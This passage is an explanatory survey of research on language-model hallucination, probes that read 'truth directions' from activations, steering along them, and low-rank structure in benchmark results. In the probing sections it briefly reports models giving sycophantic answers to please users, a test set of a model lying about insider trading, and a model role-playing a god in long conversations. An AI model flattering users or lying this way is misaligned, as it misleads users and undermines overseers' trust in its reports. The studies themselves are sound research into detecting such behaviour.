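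The construction moves the information from the number of dimensions into the digits of the coordinates. Recording a random pairing of 1,000 couples takes log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits. Once the wives are numbered, giving each husband a number from 1 to 1,000 takes about 10 bits, or about 10,000 bits in total. So the three-dimensional version contains no less information than the large table.

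Learning from text is similarly demanding. In *Relational Learning in Pre-Trained Models*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) treat the world as m relations of different strengths and training data as random draws from them. They prove that recovering the strengths to within a total error of ε takes at least on the order of m/ε² draws, so doubling the number of relations roughly doubles the data needed for the same error.

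### Facts that appear only once in training

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. The statement 572 < 120523 is systematic, because anyone who has learned the rule for comparing numbers can apply it to numbers they have never seen. Where someone ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday is an arbitrary fact, and a model that hasn't read about it usually can't infer it.

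Kalai and Vempala show that arbitrary facts put a lower limit on the error rate of a base model. A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to match the text in a large collection. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". In its setting, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers and independently of every other question.

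The floor depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. Replies of "I don't know" don't count as answers. If the data contain ten statements of birthdays, with Einstein's appearing four times, Curie's three times and three other people's once each, the singleton rate is 3/10.

Singletons, the people who appear only once in the data, can be used to estimate how much is missing from the data. If 30 per cent of the statements in a large sample concern singletons, then about 30 per cent of further statements will concern people who aren't in the sample at all. A base model learns to give dates about as often as its source does, even for people it has never read about, and each date it gives for those people has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The predicted errors therefore fall mostly on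 people missing from the data.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how much probability the model gives to its more confident answers and how much the training source gives to those same answers.

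They also describe an algorithm with no miscalibration that comes close to this floor. For a singleton rate of 20 per cent and δ = 0, the two results give:

| Training examples | Error rate is at least | The algorithm's error rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10,000,000,000 | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The floor is close to the singleton rate only when the training set is very large, which it is for current models.

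### What "I don't know" changes

A model can avoid the floor by declining to answer. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a program that answers only the questions it can look up in a reliable database. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors of this kind are inevitable only for base models. A model that avoids them must be miscalibrated, as measured by δ, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if δ were far from zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the training text better.

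Later training could teach a model to decline to answer, but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. They suggest stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90 per cent sure.

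When a few checked facts are used to correct the rest, a model that declines to answer is more useful than one that guesses, because the checker can see which facts to look up. The checker still has to find the missing date, since declining doesn't supply it.

Suppose a model has guessed the birthdays of 10,000 people it has never read about. About 27 of the guesses will be right. Checking a hundred would show that the whole group is unreliable, which is useful. But knowing that a birthday is wrong still leaves 364 possible dates, whereas knowing that a yes-or-no answer is wrong reveals the right one. Specifying a birthday takes about 8.5 bits, and ruling out one date provides only about 0.004 bits. Knowing the error pattern therefore corrects almost nothing, even though the pattern is very simple, with a 1 for nearly every guess to mark it as wrong.

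The clerk's colleague could correct every train time because each was a real time shifted by an hour in the same direction. Guessed birthdays can't be corrected this way because they don't share a single error.

Models learn arbitrary facts that appear repeatedly in their training data. Kalai and colleagues say that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. But a model has to store each such fact separately, because these facts follow no pattern. A million random birthdays take about 8.5 million bits to store and can't be compressed further.

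Limited storage may therefore also cause errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest it as one possible reason models invent references to books and articles. The singleton argument doesn't explain those errors well, because most publications appear many times, for instance in indexes and on their authors' web pages.

### Objections to the floor

The theory has an unusual definition of truth. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a fact is a statement that the source of the training data can produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia would count as an error. The theory's floor on errors therefore counts some correct inferences as mistakes, although this hardly matters for birthdays, which a model can't infer.

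Das and Srivastava also find that a model can't escape the floor just by giving up calibration. Under the framework's main assumptions, any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, also produce false ones, and more data alone can't prevent this.

One of those assumptions is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that in science, known results make some untested ideas much more plausible than others. They add a middle band, called the frontier, of statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If each statement on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods there lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). The expected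 ratio is one discovery per falsehood when the probability is 50 per cent, and nine per falsehood when it is 90 per cent.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. The correct answers were newer than the models' original training data. In both fields, a higher share of training facts that appeared only once led to more correct proposals. They also cite *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), in whose simulations the novelty of the training data affected error rates as Kalai and Vempala predict.

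A model can sometimes infer new chemistry from old chemistry, which is a serious objection to treating every unseen fact as arbitrary. But that is no reason to expect it to infer people's birthdays. Even with new chemistry, a checker who relied on inference alone would accept some falsehoods.

### From arithmetic to identification numbers

A fact is highly inferable when a reliable rule connects it to many others, but a model may still fail to apply the rule. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three, but the correct answer is one. They suggest that models find this difficult partly because they process text in chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through a problem before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly. A better procedure can correct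 a whole class of errors like this at once, but only for facts that a procedure can generate.

The table below runs from the most inferable facts to the least.

| Kind of fact | What other facts can settle | What still needs its own check |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Everything, because a few rules cover every case | Nothing, once the rules are right |
| Geography | Distances and directions, which follow from positions, as with the 100 cities | The position of each place |
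| Taxonomy | Most traits of a species, which follow from the group it belongs to | The group, and any exceptions such as flightless birds |
| Country of birth | The whole answer, if the city is known | The city of birth |
| Nationality | The likely answer, because most people are citizens of the country where they were born | People who moved or whose parents came from elsewhere |
| Properties of new materials | The odds, because similar materials often behave alike | Each promising candidate |
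| Marriages | Who is not married to whom, because each person has one spouse | Nearly every couple |
| Birthdays | Almost nothing, because one person's date has no bearing on another's | Every person |
| Identification numbers | At most a sign of error, such as the final digit of an ISBN, which exposes a single wrong digit but not the right one | Every number |

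## Probing studies of how models represent truth

The relations between facts in the world limit what a checker can infer from a few facts. A model's beliefs could be more or less structured than the facts, and one way to find out is to look inside the model.

Each layer of a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) in a statement as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers usually take the last token's list and treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. In many models, the points for true statements lie mostly to one side of the points for false ones. The direction along which the two groups separate is called a truth direction.

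If the same truth direction worked for every subject, a few labeled statements might be enough to find it and read all of the model's beliefs, but that would not show whether the beliefs are correct.

### Three ways to find a truth direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. A researcher averages the activations for some true statements and subtracts the average for some false ones. This gives an arrow from the false group to the true group. If an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, the arrow would be (2, 0). Only the first number would then matter, and a new statement would count as true if that number was above 2, halfway between 1 and 3.

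Logistic regression searches for the arrow that best separates the labelled examples. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, give the usual formula. Let h be an activation, with y = 1 if the answer is correct and y = −1 if it is wrong. The search looks for the weights w and the offset b that minimise the average of

log(1 + e^(−y(w·h + b)))

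plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖². The first part is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The penalty keeps the weights small, because a probe with thousands of weights and few examples could otherwise fit the examples by accident.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It shows the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". It then subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "yes". If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two answers being true, the loss for each question is

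(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, whereas 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01.

Swapping the two probabilities, to 0.1 and 0.9, also gives a loss of 0.01. The search therefore finds a line but not which end of it means "true", and someone has to supply that one bit, for instance by checking a few statements. A probe could also get a low loss by tracking any other property that only one of the two answers has, such as agreement with a persona.

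Contrast-consistent search usually does worse than a probe trained with labels. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. On the small model GPT-2, the search had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe trained with labels had 0.80. On the larger Qwen2-7B, the scores were 0.80 and 0.94.

A direct calculation can also find the line. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, takes pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracts one statement's activation from the other's, and finds the direction in which these differences are largest overall. Swapping the two statements in a pair reverses their difference but leaves the line unchanged, so the calculation doesn't depend on which statement is labeled true. Someone still has to know the facts to write the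 pairs. On 45 pairs about well-known facts, the line had an AUROC of 0.938 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, compared with 0.989 for a trained probe.

### Why the word "not" can reverse a probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found truth directions for simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and reported that the directions carried over to other topics and sentence structures. But probes trained on plain statements often failed on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

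*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) traces this to a second dimension. Among affirmative statements, a single direction accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation related to truth, and every other direction accounts for much less. When negated statements are included, this variation has two dimensions.

A little algebra shows how the second dimension can reverse a probe. Let a be the arrow from false to true among plain statements, and n the same arrow among negated ones. Define

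g = (a + n)/2 and p = (a − n)/2

so that a = g + p and n = g − p. The shared part, g, points towards truth whatever the wording, while p changes sign when the statement contains "not". When a difference-of-means probe trained on plain statements scores negated ones, the average gap between the true and the false ones is

a·n = ‖g‖² − ‖p‖²

On average, the probe scores true negated statements higher than false ones if g is longer than p, and lower if p is longer. If g and p are equally long, the two averages are equal. The reversal is clear in Vicidomini's model, where the direction for plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction g, however, had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

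The balance between g and p depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe on plain statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both.

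At layer 7, p accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and g for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* had studied, each accounted for about a third, and g dominated in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of the model's processing more than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

They also found that no single layer suits every task. The truth of an equation such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 becomes readable in much later layers than the truth of a statement about where Paris is, probably because the model has to calculate intermediate results first. Statements about how many cities in a list of five are in Germany also become readable late. With only two cities, the model could compare the facts directly instead of counting, and the truth direction appeared in an early layer.

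### How few labels are enough

Cho and colleagues measured how many dimensions of a model's activations distinguish correct from incorrect answers. They tested 11 models with between 124 million and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each model, they reduced the activations to the few dimensions that varied most closely with the labels, then trained a probe on those dimensions alone.

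Every model did best with two to eight dimensions. GPT-2's AUROC was 0.72 with one dimension, 0.76 with three and 0.62 with 32. The extra dimensions contain variation unrelated to correctness, which a probe can't separate from the signal using a limited number of labels. Within the best few dimensions, comparing an answer's distance from the average correct answer with its distance from the average incorrect one worked about as well as a trained probe.

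This method needs few labels because averages can be estimated from a small number of examples. On GPT-2, its AUROC was 0.60 with five labels, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. Cho and colleagues describe the result for 25 labels as 90 per cent of the score with all the data. A conference abstract of the same study, also titled *The Confidence Manifold*, gives slightly different figures of 89 per cent and three to eight dimensions, from nine models.

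The 90 per cent figure overstates the gain, because guessing already scores an AUROC of 0.5. The 25 labels raised the score by 0.19 out of a possible 0.26 or so, which is nearly three quarters. At an AUROC of 0.69, the method still ranks a random incorrect answer above a random correct one 31 per cent of the time. It separates correct from incorrect answers better in stronger models, reaching 0.91 on Qwen2-7B with 400 labels.

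The "two to eight dimensions" are unrelated to the low rank that matrix completion needs. They describe where in its activations the model stores its judgments of truth, but this doesn't tell us whether one judgment predicts another. Even a single direction can represent any set of beliefs, because each statement has its own position along it.

### Different tasks, different directions

The source of the labels also matters. Azizian and colleagues tested whether a probe that works on one task works on others. They applied their probes to answers the model had written itself, which a second model had labelled as correct or incorrect. The seven tasks included general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and the main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B.

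Probes for general knowledge transferred fairly well to each other's tasks, but those for biology and mathematics worked poorly outside their own subjects. The probes also pointed in different directions, with a cosine below 0.5 for most pairs (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Azizian and colleagues call these pairs near-orthogonal, although a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. The most similar pair, from two general knowledge tasks, had a cosine above 0.7. Probes with more similar directions transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59.

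Even a probe trained on six tasks did much worse on a seventh than a probe trained on that task. Azizian and colleagues also used labels from the seventh task to find the best weighted combination of the other six tasks' directions, but this combination still did worse than the seventh task's own probe. They conclude that models have several truth directions that no single probe can capture.

A user could trust only the answers that a probe rates very highly. Azizian and colleagues aimed to accept no more than 30 per cent of wrong answers on an unfamiliar task. An ordinary probe accepted 34 per cent of wrong answers on average. The most cautious method accepted 9 per cent, but it also accepted only 24 per cent of correct answers, compared with 52 per cent for the ordinary probe.

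*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even smaller cosines between directions from general science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA. Across five models, no cosine was above 0.31, and most were below 0.17.

Cho and colleagues found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA transferred poorly, with AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets of questions. When they trained probes on several sets and tested them on one left out, the average AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five models with at least a billion parameters, but improved little in the three versions of GPT-2. The five larger models had also been given extra training to follow instructions, so size may not explain the difference.

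Cho and colleagues' result is more encouraging than that of Azizian and colleagues, but they gave the model ready-made right and wrong answers to read, whereas Azizian and colleagues judged answers that the model had produced. A model may find it easier to recognise mistakes in a text it is given than to recognise its own, and correcting its beliefs mostly involves its own mistakes.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

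A probe that fails to transfer has not found a general direction, but the model may still have one. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides of the dispute can be right. They propose that a model has some directions that work for every kind of truth, some that work for only one, and others in between.

They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement:

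| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

They added two kinds of lie. To collect sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model changed its answer to please the user, the new answer counted as a lie. In the other set, which they call expectation-inverted, the user asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. False statements then followed the user's request, so the true statements counted as lies.

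Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 when tested on the kind of statement it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie, barely better than guessing. On the expectation-inverted set, a probe that followed literal truth would score near 0, because the labels are reversed, and one that followed the user's expectations would score near 1, but the actual score was not close to either.

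A probe trained on all the sets together did well on each one, about as well as the best single probe for that set. So a general direction exists, but finding it required examples of each kind of lie. Azizian and colleagues tested their mixtures on a task that was missing from the training data, so the two results are compatible. The difference matters to someone with only a few labels, because each new kind of statement may need its own.

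### A better measure of similarity

The ordinary cosine between two probes can make them look more different than they are. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data vary in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. A probe's weights in the other dimensions barely affect its scores but still affect the cosine.

The remedy is to weight each dimension by how much the activations vary. If u and v are two probe directions and Σ is the covariance of the test data, the weighted cosine is

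uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

For example, the directions (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have an ordinary cosine of 1/10, so they look nearly unrelated. But if the first dimension has a variance of 100, the other two each have a variance of 1, and all three vary independently, the weighted cosine is 100/109, or about 0.92. The two probes would rank most statements similarly.

In tests on Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. This weakens the argument that small cosines indicate separate kinds of truth, although probes still sometimes fail to transfer.

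The 98 per cent is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. If one of the probes was trained on that kind of data and is nearly perfect, any probe with similar scores will also do well. Calculating the measure requires a probe trained on labelled data from the new domain, so it is more useful for explaining past failures than for predicting new ones.

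### General and specific directions side by side

Ying and colleagues then looked for several truth directions in the same model. They trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. Repeating this gave five general directions, all at right angles to each other. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which the model lies about insider trading.

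After removing these and some directions that only a few domains share, they repeated the process within each domain. The remaining directions were accurate in their own domain but close to chance accuracy in the others. In a separate test, they erased everything that a simple probe could use to recognise one kind of truth. Probes trained on the other kinds still worked in their own domains and in some, but not all, of the others.

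The five general directions carry much the same information about whether a statement is true, so finding five doesn't mean that truth has five independent parts. Researchers can try to read that information from any of the five.

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant, also changes the directions. In the base versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the main sets of true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. Ying and colleagues suggest that the growing separation between the directions may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes the behaviour.

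### Pushing a model along its truth direction

If a truth direction controlled what a model says, researchers could correct mistakes by adding it to the activations. Ying and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, measuring the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Adding the directions for specific domains raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, while adding the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent.

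The intervention helped mostly on questions where the model already favoured the right answer, by making the model more confident in it. It had almost no effect where the model favoured the wrong answer, so it seldom corrected mistakes.

Cho and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect on TruthfulQA. Qwen2-7B got 56 per cent of 617 questions wrong. Pushing the model towards correctness lowered its error rate to 52 per cent, and pushing it the other way raised the rate to 61 per cent. Pushing it in random directions had almost no effect, so the truth direction influences the answers, but most of the errors remained when the model was pushed towards correctness.

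Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) found much stronger effects in *From Directions to Cones*. They asked models "yes" or "no" questions about simple facts, such as whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and searched for directions that reversed the answers. In Qwen2.5-7B they found five directions at right angles to one another, and removing any mixture of them that they tested almost always made the model deny facts it had previously affirmed. In Gemma-2-2B the success rate fell from 100 per cent with one direction to 27 per cent with five.

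These directions may represent the model's answer more than the truth of the statement. The search favoured directions that made the model answer "yes" to false statements when added and "no" to true statements when removed. A direction that only represents "say yes" would meet both conditions. Yu and colleagues checked that the changes left other behaviour mostly intact, but a "say yes" direction could pass that check too.

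### Truth directions that reverse in conversation

So far the probes have mostly been applied to isolated statements. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested whether a truth direction keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B using basic questions with both possible answers, then applied it to the same model later in a conversation.

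Lampinen and colleagues began with a short exchange in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for false answers. The probe soon rated false answers as more factual than true ones. It might have learned only which answer the model is supposed to give, so they trained a new probe on examples with and without the opposite-day exchange. The new probe had to distinguish true answers from false ones in both cases.

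The new probe also reversed after two longer conversations, rating wrong answers as more factual than right ones, but only on questions about the conversation's subject. In one conversation, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claims to be a god. The probe still gave sensible readings for general science. The model's answers followed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 78 per cent to 0 on the chakra questions but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts.

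Replaying a script that the model had not written had much the same effect. When a script had two copies of the model argue for and against being conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even when they covered similar ideas. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the model is playing a role and has not changed what it knows.

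The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Contrast-consistent search was no more reliable. It usually did worse than chance on questions relevant to a long conversation and sometimes failed on general facts too.

Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, which they chose to be dramatic. Still, labels collected at the start of a conversation may give the wrong reading later, and checks on unrelated facts wouldn't reveal the error. A checker would need to verify some statements about the conversation's subject, after the point where the model may have changed its role.

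### Why a truth direction forms

Language models are pretrained to predict text that isn't labeled true or false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that models learn to represent truth because true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

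As evidence, they cite a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators marked whether each event happened. The annotators marked about 2.1 per cent of the events as definitely false. If these were scattered at random, both events in a pair from the same article would be false about 0.04 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09 per cent. This evidence is indirect because such labels record how a text presents an event, and an article that says an event did not happen has not made a false claim.

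Their main evidence comes from a toy model. Each training example contains a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that can tell whether the first pair is true knows whether to trust its memory for the second. When there are many possible attributes, this is worth

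−ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per example. That is one bit when half the examples are true and only 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are true.

The toy model detects falsehood by subtraction. When it reads a subject, it cancels the code for that subject and adds a code for the attribute it remembers. When it reads an attribute, it adds the code for the subject it associates with that attribute and cancels the attribute's own code. If the codes have length 1 and are at right angles, and the model gives each the same weight, reading "France, Paris" produces

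−France + France + Paris − Paris = 0

whereas "France, Tokyo" produces

−France + Japan + Paris − Tokyo

which has a squared length of 4.

The next step rescales the model's activations to a fixed length. After a true pair, the prediction for the second attribute makes up more of the total, so the model gives the attribute it memorized a higher probability. After a false pair, the leftover codes take up some of the length, which lowers that probability. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a straight boundary separates true pairs from false ones in this model with the rescaling, but not without it.

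In experiments with 512 subjects and 99 per cent true examples, the model learned in two phases. It memorised nearly all the facts within about 1,000 batches of training. A truth direction appeared suddenly after about 7,500 batches, and the model then began to rely less on memorised facts after a false statement. Small models trained on English sentences with the same pattern of true and false pairs also went through both phases.

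The mechanism may be more complicated in large models, but Ravfogel and colleagues found similar behaviour in Llama3-8B. The model gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the model's average activations on true and false sentences tended to restore some of the lost probability.

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose a related explanation, that a model learns to recognise different kinds of author, some more truthful than others, and continues a text as the same author would. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this account assumes truthful and untruthful authors use different words. Their own toy model has no differences in style to learn from, so it shows that a truth direction can also form when a model compares statements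 with its memory.

Both explanations could be true of the same model. The persona account fits the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues observed, since the readings changed with the role the model was playing. The memory account better explains how a model can recognise a false statement that has no telltale style.

### When a false belief looks true

In the toy model, "true" means only that an attribute matches the one the model has stored. Suppose most of the training text gave Sydney as the capital of Australia. The model would store Sydney, so the codes would cancel for "Australia, Sydney" and put that statement on the true side, while "Australia, Canberra" would fall on the false side. A probe trained on 25 correctly labelled facts about other countries could decode this belief perfectly and still classify "Australia, Sydney" as true.

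The persona account leads to the same result, because an error that appears mainly in encyclopaedias and textbooks will look like something a reliable author would write. Neither account includes a way for the model to compare its memory with the world.

Vicidomini's results suggest that truth directions are less informative where a model knows less. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed only 32 per cent of a sample of statements from a broader set of facts. On that set, AUROC fell from 0.938 to 0.792 for the single direction and from 0.989 to 0.854 for a trained probe.

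On TruthfulQA, however, Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B how likely each answer was to be true, and its replies had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing. Comparing each answer's activations with the average activations for correct and incorrect answers gave an AUROC of 0.93. The activations therefore separate correct answers from popular misconceptions even when the model's stated confidence does not, which would make it possible to correct some of its errors.

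It is less clear whether the method detects the model's knowledge that the misconceptions are false or something else the misconceptions have in common, such as their usual phrasing. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length as an explanation and found that the signal remained after paraphrasing. But probes trained on TruthfulQA did poorly on other questions, and the AUROC was 0.80 even for the smallest version of GPT-2, which seems unlikely to know the truth behind so many myths.

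A feature that misconceptions share could still help correct a model's beliefs, because a probe trained on a few known myths could use it to find many others. But a mistake that reliable sources repeat would probably lack that feature, so the probe would probably miss it.

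## Tables of answers from many models

A probe reads one model at a time, but researchers can also compare many models' answers to the same questions, because developers test their models on shared benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. An entry is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not, so each row is one model's error pattern with the 1s and 0s swapped.

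If such a table has a low effective dimension, a few of a model's answers could predict many others. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) gives a common way to write this down. Each model i has a short list of numbers u_i, each question j has a list v_j of the same length, and the chance that the model answers the question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−u_i·v_j))

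where u_i·v_j means multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up the results. A total of 0 gives a 50 per cent chance, 2 gives 88 per cent and −2 gives 12 per cent. Suppose each list has two numbers, and the answers of earlier models have already fixed the lists for the questions. A new model then has only two unknowns. A handful of its answers would give a rough estimate of both, and so a prediction for every other question.

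### Models that fail alike and questions that fail together

A table can have few dimensions without being any use for anchoring. Suppose four models answer six questions like this:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The table has rank 1, the lowest possible, because the models all fail on the same questions, so no model can be used to correct another. But the errors within a row follow no rule, so checking model A on the first five questions gives no basis for predicting its result on the sixth. Model B's result on the sixth question would show whether model A got it right, but getting that result requires someone to have already looked up the answer. Checking question 2 corrects all four models on that question but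 doesn't help with question 3.

Now suppose the results are these:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This table has a higher rank, 2, but is much better for anchoring. Each model gets the first three questions all right or all wrong, and the same is true of the last three, so checking one answer from each group shows which answers in the model's row are right. The models differ in which questions they get wrong, and A and B never get the same question right.

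Anchoring requires this correlation between questions and a way to tell which questions belong together before anyone knows their answers. For example, if the first three questions and the seventh are all about Roman emperors, a checker can guess that they belong together. A grouping that can be found only from the answer key doesn't help with a question whose answer isn't in the key.

### A few factors behind many scores

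Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain why the columns of a table rise and fall together. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied it to 29 models, many of them from the GPT-3 generation, and 27 tasks. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors accounted for 82 per cent of the variation. Burnell and colleagues interpret them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the ability to predict the next word).

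The fit was poor, as they had expected with so few models. The comparative fit index was 0.70, and analysts usually want at least 0.9. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced similar groups of tasks.

Newer models' scores seem to vary along even fewer dimensions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23 per cent of the table. In the parts without gaps, two factors explained more than 90 per cent of the variation. When they hid some scores and completed the table at rank 2, the median error was 4.6 points. Scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. When they fitted the method only on older models and tested it on 27 newly released ones, the median error was 4.8 points. This is close to the best anyone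 could expect, because changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than five points.

However, the columns in both studies are whole tasks or benchmarks. Each entry averages many answers, which cancels out most of the details specific to one question. Correcting single beliefs requires those details.

*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyses a table of 5,055 models and 858 questions from six benchmarks, with one column per question. The factors largely group questions by benchmark. Arithmetic problems, questions about everyday procedures and questions that invite misconceptions each dominate a different factor. A model's performance on some arithmetic problems therefore mainly predicts its performance on others. This grouping is visible without an answer key, but it is very coarse.

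### Ten questions in place of thousands

In *Anchor Points*, Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) tried to predict a model's answers to individual questions. They tested 87 combinations of model and prompt on six language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For every pair of questions, they measured how closely confidence in the two correct answers was correlated across the models. They then chose a few questions, called anchor points, that best represented the others.

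An anchor point differs from an anchor because the benchmark's answer key already gives the correct answer to every question. The method avoids running a new model on the whole benchmark, whereas sparse anchoring is meant to reduce the work of finding out what is true.

Using 1 to 30 anchor points ranked models better than using the same number of random questions in 29 of 30 comparisons. The tables of confidence also had low rank. Two to seven patterns, depending on the task, reproduced all 87 rows with an average error of 0.1 or less.

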